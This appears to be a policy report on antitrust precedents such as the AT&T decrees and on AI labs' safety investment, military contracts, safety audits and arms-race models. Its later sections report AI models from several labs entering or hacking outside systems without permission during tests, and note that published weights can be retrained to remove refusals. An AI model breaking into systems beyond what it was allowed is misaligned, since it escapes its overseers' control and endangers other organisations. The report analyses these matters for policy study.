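About 42 percent of the free patents were mainly useful in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about, but almost none of the additional citations came from that industry. The published version of the study (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) also finds a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

Competitors could now legally build telephones with AT&T's technology, but they could hardly sell them, because AT&T's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones. A witness told Congress that a patent licence was useless to a manufacturer with "no market in which you can sell the product". There was also still room for invention in telephone technology, since AT&T's own patenting in the field showed no sign of slowing. In other industries, the decree let newcomers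 use AT&T's inventions and barred AT&T from competing against them.

### Teaching as well as licensing

AT&T had begun sharing the transistor, its most important invention, before the decree. In April 1952 it held a nine-day course for more than 100 people from almost 40 companies, and over 30 companies then bought licences for a $25,000 advance each. Executives did not want to draw attention to AT&T's market power while the government was trying to break up the company. Some of its engineers also hoped to learn from other firms' improvements.

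*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) found that patents building on the transistor jumped after 1952, especially in distant fields of technology. Companies that attended the course increased their patenting most relative to their earlier level, although companies that did not attend account for most of the total increase. Patenting did not jump again when AT&T cut its royalty from 5 to 2 percent of the transistor's price in 1953, so permission and instruction both seem to have mattered more than the royalty rate. The role of instruction is harder to establish, because the companies that sent engineers to the course may already have had the most ambitious plans for transistors.

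The licences also helped foreign companies. Sony, then a small and struggling firm, licensed the transistor in 1953 and had an internationally successful pocket radio by 1957.

### The 1984 break-up

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, for refusing to connect competitors' equipment and long-distance lines to its local networks. The Defense Department again wanted a settlement, but this time the official in charge of the case, William Baxter, insisted on a break-up. AT&T agreed in January 1982. Two years later its local operations became seven independent companies, which had to offer every long-distance carrier equal access and could not manufacture equipment. They were free to buy from anyone, and Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986.

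*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares 232 groups of technologies where AT&T had been active with 6,144 related groups where it had not. Patenting by US inventors rose 19 percent more in AT&T's fields (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 31 percent), or about 1,065 extra patents a year. Patenting in the two sets had followed the same trend since 1970. The early 1980s also brought software patents and new rules for data services, but excluding patents in those two areas still leaves an increase of 16 percent.

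Competition can lead companies to patent more of the research they were already doing. In this case they also did more research. Other telecommunications companies raised their research spending from about 4 to 6 percent of sales, and their patents covered a wider range of technical approaches. The same study found that oil-related patents rose 15 percent after the 1911 break-up of Standard Oil, which had used its control of oil transport to shut out competing refiners.

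AT&T and its former parts filed about 107 (24 percent) fewer patents a year than expected from similar companies' filings. IBM makes up about half of that comparison group, and the government dropped its own break-up suit against IBM on the day it announced AT&T's break-up. If the end of the suit encouraged IBM to invest more, the comparison exaggerates AT&T's loss. Either way, other companies' gains were many times larger. In telecommunications, the 1984 break-up increased other companies' patenting, which free access to AT&T's patents had not done.

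### What happened to Bell Labs

Patents are a poor measure of basic research, and the most disputed effect of the break-up is its effect on Bell Labs. Before 1984, a levy on the revenue of most local telephone companies paid for the laboratory's research, so its managers could support work with no obvious use. The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) argues that the end of this levy, together with new competition, started the decline of long-term research there.

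Watzinger and Schnitzer think basic research survived. They point out that AT&T's successors produced about 16 more highly cited patents a year than expected, and that work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990 later won four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards. The prizes are weaker evidence than they appear. One was for the discovery of the fractional quantum Hall effect, published in 1982, before the break-up took effect. Prizes also don't show which projects a more cautious laboratory never began.

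In *Bell system R&D activities*, Noll (1987) found no major change in staffing or funding in the first years after the breakup, though he expected more secrecy and worried that funding would become unstable. His later figures, cited by the National Research Council, show about 1,200 researchers in 1981, 1,920 across the successor laboratories in 1997 and 1,570 in 2001. Spending on research and development rose from $3.2 billion in 1981 to $6 billion in 2001. US prices roughly doubled over that period, so real spending barely grew unless those figures are already adjusted for inflation.

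Basic physics declined much further. According to Physics Today's *Bell Labs research regroups as parent Lucent shrinks*, Bell Labs had 300 to 400 researchers in the physical sciences in the late 1970s and eventually only about 60. Much of the reduction came during a market slump in the early 1990s and after 1999. By 1999, AT&T had chosen to spin off its equipment business, with most of Bell Labs, as a separate company called Lucent. The break-up removed the laboratory's secure income, but later business decisions and downturns determined the timing and depth of the cuts.

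Other firms did not necessarily take over this work. *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) finds that as large companies withdrew from science, fewer patents drew on novel research. Start-ups filled the gap in the life sciences and information technology but neglected chemicals and materials. This is a correlation across many companies, most of which never faced a break-up, but it suggests that the gain in telecommunications patents may have come with a loss of some long-term physics research.

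### IBM and Microsoft

Two other American cases are famous for opening up computing, but the evidence for their effects is much weaker. In June 1969, five months after the Justice Department sued IBM for monopolisation, the company announced that it would charge separately for software it had included with its computers. Independent software firms no longer had to compete with programs that seemed free. Some histories credit the lawsuit with creating the software industry, but independent firms already existed, IBM had been reviewing its pricing before the suit, and giving software away was becoming expensive.

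In the Microsoft case, which began in 1998, the courts found that the company had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. An appeals court overturned an order to split the company in two, and the final settlement made Microsoft disclose technical interfaces so that other companies' software could work with Windows. Supporters of the case say that it left room for Google to grow, but Google was founded in the year of the lawsuit, and nobody can observe how Microsoft would have treated it otherwise. By contrast, *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (Wentian Zhang, 2024) cites a study by Bittlingmayer and Hazlett that linked earlier enforcement against Microsoft, from 1991 to 1997, to falls in the market value of computer companies. But share prices reflect expected profits, which competition can reduce while speeding up innovation.

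### When enforcement weakens

Wentian Zhang studied what happens when a government cuts back antitrust enforcement. In 2013 the Justice Department closed four of its seven antitrust field offices, in Atlanta, Cleveland, Dallas and Philadelphia, to save money. The study follows 10,444 start-ups from 2008 to 2017 and compares those whose nearest office was farther away after the closures with the rest.

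Venture funding fell by about $683,000 per affected start-up per year, or 27 percent of the average. The estimated fall is 17 percent in a model better suited to data in which most start-ups raise nothing in a given year. Affected start-ups also applied for 12.5 to 17.2 percent fewer patents, and the number of start-ups receiving their first venture funding fell by 11.8 percent in the affected states. The fall in funding was concentrated in industries with a few dominant companies, which fits the theory that investors feared what those companies would do to newcomers.

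The comparison has a serious weakness, because the surviving offices were in New York, Chicago and San Francisco. The unaffected group therefore includes Silicon Valley, where investment boomed in the following years. Funding in the two groups had moved in parallel before 2013, and the affected states' economies did not slow afterwards, but neither fact rules out a boom specific to technology start-ups around San Francisco. The field offices also dealt mainly with crimes such as price-fixing, which have little to do with whether a large company can crush a small one. The study is useful evidence that enforcement need not frighten investors, but the size of the effect is doubtful.

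### South Korea's conditional support

South Korea disciplined its champions while it was still building them. In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), the economist Alice Amsden argued that many governments subsidised industry, but South Korea's demanded results in return. It controlled the banks and offered companies cheap loans and protection from imports. It also set targets, above all for exports, and could withdraw support from firms that missed them. Exports were a good test because a company could not meet its target by lobbying officials or overcharging customers at home.

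Economists have since measured the effects of the government's drive to build up heavy and chemical industries between 1973 and 1979. Nathan Lane's *Manufacturing Revolutions* found that the chosen industries grew faster than others, and that they and their customers kept benefiting after the drive ended. Jaedo Choi and Andrei Levchenko found that subsidised firms were still larger 30 years later. Minho Kim, Munseob Lee and Yongseok Shin found that individual factories became more productive, but that labour and capital were so badly distributed among them that the chosen industries' overall productivity did not improve relative to others.

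These studies measure the whole programme, so they cannot separate the effects of export targets and cheap credit. Amsden's claim that discipline made the difference is plausible but rests mainly on her comparisons with countries that gave subsidies without conditions. Most South Korean firms accepted the terms to get the money, so open conflict arose only when the state withdrew its support.

### Why the results differ from China's

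Rong and colleagues found that investment in the Chinese industries most exposed to the 2021 platform guidelines fell by about 23 percent relative to other industries. This figure is not directly comparable with the AT&T results, because the AT&T studies mostly measure patents rather than investment. The policies also differed in ways that probably mattered.

An engineer in 1956 could find out that AT&T's existing patents were free and that AT&T would not enter the engineer's industry, but a Chinese founder in 2021 could not be certain what had changed. The guidelines also gave start-ups no new technology. Their limits on exclusive deals resembled the 1984 remedy, but they also restricted acquisitions, and selling to a large platform was one way for a start-up's investors to get their money back.

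Both AT&T cases lasted more than seven years, and courts could enforce the terms that ended them. China's agencies acted within months, with little prospect that a court would restrain them. The slow American procedure did not measurably reduce innovation. Between 1974 and 1980, while the second lawsuit was pending, patenting in AT&T's fields did not differ significantly from patenting in similar fields. Smaller companies had little reason to worry, since the government was threatening only AT&T. Politics still influenced the American cases. The Defense Department's lobbying helped AT&T avoid a break-up in 1956, and the company stayed whole for another 28 years.

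The American studies also covered longer periods in which benefits could appear. The study of the 1956 decree covers six years after its terms became likely, and the study of the break-up covers nearly nine, compared with twelve months for the Chinese study. But patents in AT&T's fields began to pull ahead in 1983, only a year after the settlement. The shorter study period therefore explains China's result less well than the uncertainty and the lack of any shared technology do.

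### What could a lab be made to share?

AI labs keep most of their know-how secret, so a decree that freed only their patents would spread little of it. Other kinds of sharing would have larger effects and larger risks.

| What the lab shares | Closest precedent | What others gain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 1956 decree | Legal permission | The most valuable methods are secret |
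| Training methods, explained by staff | 1952 transistor course | The ability to build better models | Foreign labs may learn them too |
| Use of its models on equal terms | 1984 equal-access rules | A fair chance to sell products built on the models | Someone has to check that the terms really are equal |
| Model weights | None close | A finished model | No one can recall the copies |

The transistor patents were already public when AT&T licensed them, because an inventor has to publish an invention to patent it. The licence gave companies permission to use the patents, and the course gave them practical advice, but they still needed engineers and a factory to make anything. Model weights, by contrast, are the finished product, and anyone with enough chips can use them at once. An order to publish them would also reveal information that foreign governments could not previously read.

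A lab that keeps its weights private can monitor use, block dangerous requests or withdraw a model, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Once it publishes the weights, users can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and no court can retrieve the copies. Open-weight models are useful to governments as insurance against losing access because they can't be withdrawn. But publishing a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws would also give attackers that capability permanently. A court could limit the danger by ordering the lab to license its weights only to a few domestic companies with strong security, though each additional copy would give thieves another target.

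Free model weights might not help newcomers much, because a newcomer would still need chips and customers. Some of the cloud companies that supply both also invest in leading labs. Newcomers could end up like the telephone makers of 1956, which had the right to use a technology but no practical way to sell it.

Equal access to a lab's models carries less risk, because the weights stay on the lab's servers and the lab can still cut off a dangerous user. Equal access is also closest to the remedy that increased innovation in AT&T's own industry. But regulators had spent decades trying to open AT&T's network with rules before a court broke up AT&T. Like AT&T, a lab that sells its own coding tools or office assistants has a motive to disadvantage competitors, which it could do by giving them slower service or later access to new models. A regulator would find this harder to detect than a refusal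 to connect a telephone.

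## Safety: what conflict does to the effort labs spend on it

A lab in conflict with its government may have less money and attention for safety, or it may gain new reasons to invest more. Safety investment is the money, staff and computing power a lab devotes to making its models less dangerous, along with the delays it accepts for that purpose. Companies publish too little for anyone to compare a lab's safety investment before and after a conflict yet. The available evidence is mostly about contracts, published policies and the handling of particular flaws.

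### What labs disclose

The number of staff working on safety would be an obvious measure of a lab's safety effort, but labs rarely publish it, and it is hard to decide whom to count. For example, an engineer who makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

Computing power is easier to define. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything near that share. Outsiders learned this from people who knew the team's work, not from OpenAI's accounts.

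Outsiders can see a delay but often can't tell what caused it, because a company can claim that a model that was simply late needed more testing. Some delays have little to do with making models safer. In September 2026, as Basu reports, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would put off its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". Delaying the offering might spare OpenAI some pressure from shareholders, but it does not add safety research.

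The business a lab refuses is the easiest part of its safety effort to price. *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms in February 2026, after an internal ethics review. However, refusals show which uses a company rejects, not how much it spends on research, and most of the relevant contracts are secret. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of military AI contracts that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Many are heavily redacted, and by September the government had released only one lab's contract for classified networks, OpenAI's.

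### What Anthropic's rivals signed

When a government punishes one lab for its usage limits, other labs learn that they may be punished for similar limits. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, one Pentagon official told Axios that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for talks with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

On February 23, four days before the government acted against Anthropic, Axios reported in *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted "all lawful use" of its model. OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27 and Google in late April. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms.

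| | Permitted uses | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Control of technical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's position | All lawful uses except two | Mass surveillance prohibited | Lethal autonomous warfare prohibited | None once the military has installed the model |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Deliberate domestic surveillance prohibited, "consistent with applicable laws" | May not independently direct weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" |
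| Google, as reported | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance | "Should not be used for" weapons without appropriate human oversight | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
| xAI | All lawful uses | No separate limit known | No separate limit known | Not public |

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI published part of its contract and argued that it had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. The military reaches the model through the cloud, where OpenAI runs filters and can update them. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances help oversee the work. The company refused to supply models without safety training or to install them on devices such as drones. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits.

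The weapons clause is weaker than it appears because it applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. The main directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban such weapons. OpenAI says its contract fixes today's standards even if the rules later change. The published text supports this for the testing requirements, because it gives the directive's date, but it gives no date for the policies that decide when a human must be in control. OpenAI's other protection assumes that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is probably true of a drone that has lost its connection, but a model in the cloud could still choose targets for a connected drone.

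On surveillance, OpenAI obtained almost everything Anthropic had wanted, days after Anthropic lost its contract over a similar demand. Anthropic worried that existing law lets agencies buy Americans' personal data from commercial brokers and use AI to combine it into detailed profiles. The wording OpenAI added on March 2 rules out deliberate tracking of Americans with purchased data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use the service.

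Google's terms are looser. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that the contract gives the company no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google has to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. He found no contractual guarantee against mass surveillance like the one OpenAI seemed to have. He also warned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that the unpublished clauses might undermine the published ones. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

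Anthropic's limits partly survived at OpenAI, as a mix of technical controls and references to the law. At Google they became statements of intent, and at xAI they seem to have disappeared. These differences suggest that a lab could still bargain after Anthropic's punishment. They also make the Pentagon's position harder to understand, because OpenAI can change its filters at any time, which gives it more practical control over military use than Anthropic had under its contract. Officials may have objected mainly to a supplier claiming an explicit veto, or to Anthropic in particular.

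### Did the punishment cause the change?

Labs had been loosening their limits before anyone threatened Anthropic. Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Axios reported that by mid-February 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems. They also had a commercial reason to accept the Pentagon's terms, since Claude was then the only model on the Pentagon's classified networks and removing it would leave the work to them. Google might have signed the same contract in April even without any designation.

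The Pentagon also wanted fewer refusals before the dispute became public. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) found a clause asking for a model with "minimal refusal rates" in a contract document released to The Intercept. A separate paper shows that both sides agreed to a version of that contract on February 6. OpenAI says the clause came from an earlier draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract omits it. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the final contract, but withdrew the statement within hours. If OpenAI's account is right, the company refused a demand to weaken its safeguards and the Pentagon did not punish it. But it refused in private, which would have made it easier for officials to give way.

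Civilian procurement went in the other direction. On March 6, a week after the break with Anthropic, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the government's purchasing, proposed a contract clause that would have allowed AI use "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's own policies. The agency removed both provisions in June after heavy criticism from industry, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). By objecting together to a draft rule, many suppliers won a concession that Anthropic could not win alone.

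The designation probably did make it riskier for labs to insist on explicit prohibitions in military contracts. Google reportedly feared legal and business risks if it refused the "any lawful purpose" language, and Anthropic was the only example of those risks. But a lab that drops a usage limit does not necessarily spend less on safety. OpenAI's arrangement may require more staff and engineering than a contractual ban would, because someone has to run the filters and watch how the military uses the model.

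### The White House Accord

A government can also ask labs to do more for safety. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their most powerful models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the administration's earlier emphasis on speed. The agreements came before the June export order against Anthropic, so that order cannot have started the shift.

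The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. As Mascellino describes it, each company that trains or deploys frontier models should have four layers of control. First, it should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons, and make sure the models do not break into outside systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent outside auditor. Finally, a committee of independent directors should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

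The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met officials and agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies promised only to "aim" for a meeting of the board committee by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

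It is unclear how much new safety work this will produce. A lab that already has a safety team and outside evaluators could meet the December deadline with little more than an announcement. An auditor will be more useful if it can examine unreleased models and publish its findings, but the commitments announced so far guarantee neither. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start", Basu reports, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

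The Accord is also weak evidence about the effects of conflict, because the companies agreed to it. The labs already had their own reasons to improve their controls, after a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached outside systems during tests. The June order may have made them more willing to sign, since Commerce had shown it could shut down a model within hours, but none of the signatories has said so publicly.

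Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives a broader reason to doubt that racing governments will demand much safety. He says they usually act on what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He argues that this belief holds only if a lead lasts, rules seriously slow innovation, and going faster brings a net gain in security. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so he thinks a country would gain little from a few months of extra speed. Much of his evidence that good rules need not slow innovation comes from environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to AI.

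The events of 2026 partly contradict Abiri. An administration committed to winning the race asked for audits after serious incidents, but it left compliance to the companies, as he would have expected from a government afraid of losing its lead.

### China's tests and Moonshot's missing data

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, are legally binding and cover services offered to the public in China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

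A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, in five groups, that the assessment should cover. Under the standard, providers should prepare at least 2,000 test questions. A model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. The second requirement keeps a model from passing by refusing everything. A national standard based on this one took effect in November 2025.

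These rules make Chinese labs spend staff time and computing power on filtering data and testing answers. Much of this work protects users, for example from discrimination or violations of privacy. But the first group of risks the rules list is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes calls to overthrow the political system. The tests mainly cover what a model says, so a model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computers. Because the rules apply to public services inside China, they do little to control open-weight models run abroad.

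Moonshot AI addressed dangerous capabilities more directly. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, while the previous model had scored 33 percent. The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model was still far more capable of hacking than the old one.

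Removing material from the training data suits an open-weight lab, which cannot control a model after publishing it. Restoring the missing knowledge takes more work than retraining the model to stop refusing, because users have to find suitable material and teach it to the model. A determined group could still do this.

Moonshot cited misuse as its reason for the removal, and no public evidence shows that officials ordered it. Chinese rules do require companies to filter illegal material from training data, and the government had published its draft export controls a week before the release. Moonshot may have wanted to reassure Beijing, or Washington, which had been considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. It may equally have acted on its own view of the danger. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that a lab close to the frontier will give up some capability for safety, but it cannot be counted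 as a success for state pressure without evidence that there was any.

### When "safe" means obedient

Both governments describe some demands as safety or reliability measures when they are really about whether a model does what the state wants. A safety measure reduces the harm a model may do to people, including harm an official might ask it to do, while an obedience measure makes the model follow the state's wishes, whether or not that makes anyone safer.

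Making a model refuse less often can make its military use both safer and more dangerous. Soldiers are safer if a model does not stop working halfway through a rescue, which is a good argument for fewer refusals. But the same change could remove a safeguard that protects civilians from an unlawful or mistaken order. A request for "minimal refusal rates" does not distinguish between these cases, and a lab could meet it by making the model worse at recognising danger.

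American purchasing rules also cover the opinions in a model's answers. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that in October the department told its buyers how to apply Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The civilian clause described earlier became stricter on this subject even as it dropped the ban on refusals. The March draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to keep their systems free of ideological bias, and the June draft required them to ensure it. According to Pullin and colleagues, the government could test a system without warning, using benchmarks it did not have to disclose beforehand, and a contractor whose system failed might have to pay to remove it.

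Customers can reasonably want accuracy, and a model that distorts history can cause harm. But a supplier that cannot see the test may train its model to avoid whatever it thinks officials dislike. Pullin and colleagues also warn that suppliers' own safety filters could put contractors in breach. The two countries' requirements are far from equal, since the American one applies to government contracts, while China's covers services for the general public and carries legal penalties. In both countries, however, a lab's total spending on "safety" could rise because it hired people to satisfy political requirements.

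### Punishing a lab over a flaw

The June export order is the best test of what happens when a government punishes a lab over a reported flaw. Anthropic had a new filter ready within 18 days and set aside computing power for government testing, and both are real increases in safety investment. But the company also assigned scarce staff to a jailbreak it considered minor. If it was right, those staff might have prevented more harm by working on something else.

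Punishment could also discourage labs and their partners from reporting flaws. Amazon's report of the jailbreak led to a shutdown at a company Amazon had invested in, so the next partner to find a flaw may hesitate to report it, or tell only the lab.

Labs continued to disclose incidents publicly, however. Between July and September, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had entered outside systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents. The White House responded with the Accord rather than another shutdown, which may have reassured labs that they could report such incidents. But some of these incidents affected other organisations, which might have discovered them anyway, so a lab had less to gain from silence than it would with a flaw only its own staff knew about.

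On the day the companies signed the Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. Fear of the government is only one possible reason for ignoring such warnings, and nothing in Basu's summary of the report points to it. But because labs can keep such warnings hidden, counting public disclosures cannot settle whether they became more secretive after June. A better test would compare when labs found flaws with when they reported them, before and after the order. The outside auditors could collect those dates if the companies let them.

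### Rewards for the lab that refuses

A lab that stands up to its government may gain customers who trust it more. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States on February 28, the day after Trump's order. American users uninstalled ChatGPT nearly four times as often that day as the day before, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by TechCrunch. Altman later apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and OpenAI reopened its terms. Public anger therefore got the surveillance clause changed, which Anthropic's negotiators had failed to do.

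The effect had faded by the time Google signed. Almost 600 employees, and later about a thousand, objected after news of the deal leaked, but Google kept the contract. A Google DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the agreement because the company had never clearly announced it. Laura Nolan, who left Google over its drone-footage contract in 2018, said layoffs had weakened employees and the company had since closed the internal forums where they used to organise. Google also had the excuse that most of its competitors had already agreed to the same language.

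Consumer protest seems to have been strongest when one company refused and another accepted on the same day, so that people could compare them. Such protest is a poor way to reward safety research, because app users can see that a lab turned down the Pentagon but not how much computing power it gives to testing or whether its executives listen to warnings. A lab could win customers with a principled public stand while spending less on work that nobody outside can check. Anthropic was attracting researchers from its rivals long before the dispute, so its later hires do not show that the dispute helped it recruit.

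### Anthropic's revised safety policy

Anthropic weakened one of its best-known safety commitments the same week it refused the Pentagon's demands. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. In earlier versions, the company promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not have adequate safeguards ready for them.

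Version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. It separates the steps Anthropic will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take. According to Time, the company now commits to delaying development only if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In exchange, it promised to be more open by regularly reporting on its models' risks and publishing safety goals.

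The company gave several reasons. It said that tests had shown less clearly than it had hoped whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and that governments had moved slowly on regulation and become more interested in competitiveness. It also said that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as protection against theft by the most capable states. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead.

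Hegseth also gave Amodei his ultimatum on February 24, so some readers connected it to the revision. CNN cited a person familiar with the matter who said the revision was unrelated to the Pentagon talks. An anonymous source close to the company is not strong evidence, but the content of the policy supports the denial. The limits the Pentagon wanted removed were contract terms, not part of the scaling policy, and Anthropic still refused to give them up after publishing the revision.

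OpenAI made its safety promises depend on competitors before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it said it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Both companies gave competition as a reason, and that pressure would have existed even if neither had quarrelled with its government.

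## The rival state's response

When a government slows its leading lab, foreign labs gain ground without any extra effort. Those labs may then take more risks because they have a chance of winning, and the leader may take more risks because it could now lose. Slowing a lab that was already behind should have the opposite effect. The size of these effects depends on how much each side fears losing and whether the two governments can agree to slow down together.

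### How a lead affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

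A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team does not care who wins when e is 0, and considers another team's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − D. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − D, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e) × s. Overtaking therefore pays only if:

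s − D > (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > D/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so it chooses:

leader's safety = D/e, up to a maximum of 1

The model measures capability and safety in the same units, so a lead of D = 1 is worth as much as dropping every precaution. If dropping every precaution would save a lab ten months, a six-month lead is D = 0.6 and a three-month lead is D = 0.3.

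| | Lead | Leader's safety if e = 1 | Chance of disaster if e = 1 | Leader's safety if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 0.6 | 0.6 | 40% | 1 |
| Conflict slows the leader | 0.3 | 0.3 | 70% | 0.6 |
| Conflict slows the follower | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% | 1 |

When e is 1, a conflict that halves the lead also halves the leader's safety. A conflict in the trailing country increases the leader's safety, even though nobody in the leading country has become more cautious by nature.

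The e in this formula is the follower's, since the follower has to decide whether overtaking is worth the danger. How careful an American leader can be therefore depends partly on how much people in China fear an American victory.

### Several labs, uncertain leads and states that build nothing

When there are more than two teams, D is the gap between the top two, even if both are in the same country. If two American labs have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9, a Chinese lab has 0.4, and e is 1 for all of them, the leader's safety is only 0.1 because its American competitor is so close. If Washington set the leader back by 0.3, the second lab would lead by 0.2 and safety would double, but a setback of 0.1 would tie the two American labs and reduce safety to zero. If the American labs hardly minded losing to each other, the lead over the Chinese lab would limit the leader's safety instead.

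The example matters because several American labs are close together at the frontier. A conflict that moves staff and customers from one lab to its nearest competitor may narrow the gap between the two labs, which is the gap that matters here, even if the country's lead over China stays the same.

More competitors usually add to the danger. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and e is 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give an average risk of disaster of 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed. Both results suggest that breaking up a leading lab could increase the danger, whatever its effect on innovation.

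Nobody knows the American lead precisely. Estimates for the end of 2026 ranged from about three to nine months, which corresponds to a leader's safety of 0.3 to 0.9 on the ten-month scale. Oddly, the risk in the same setting falls from 67 to 50 percent if neither of two teams knows even its own capability, because a team that cannot tell where it stands has less reason to gamble.

The hardest assumption to defend is that one actor builds the AI, chooses its safety level and feels the enmity. In practice a lab builds the model, and its government may fear defeat much more than the lab's managers do. A government that overrules a trailing lab could therefore make the foreign leader less careful. If the follower's enmity (e) rises from 0.6 to 1 because officials take over its decisions, a leader that is 0.6 ahead lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.6, even though no one's capability has changed.

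### What later models change

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Each state's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety, and its chance of winning is:

P(state 1 wins) = exp(m × k₁) ÷ [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

The number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A state that outperforms its rival by 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 10 and 99 percent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches D/e again. When m is low, cutting corners hardly improves a state's chances, so both states stay careful and a conflict that halves the lead does much less harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low early in a technology's development and to rise as researchers learn what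 works. If they are right, the same conflict with a lab would be more dangerous late in the race.

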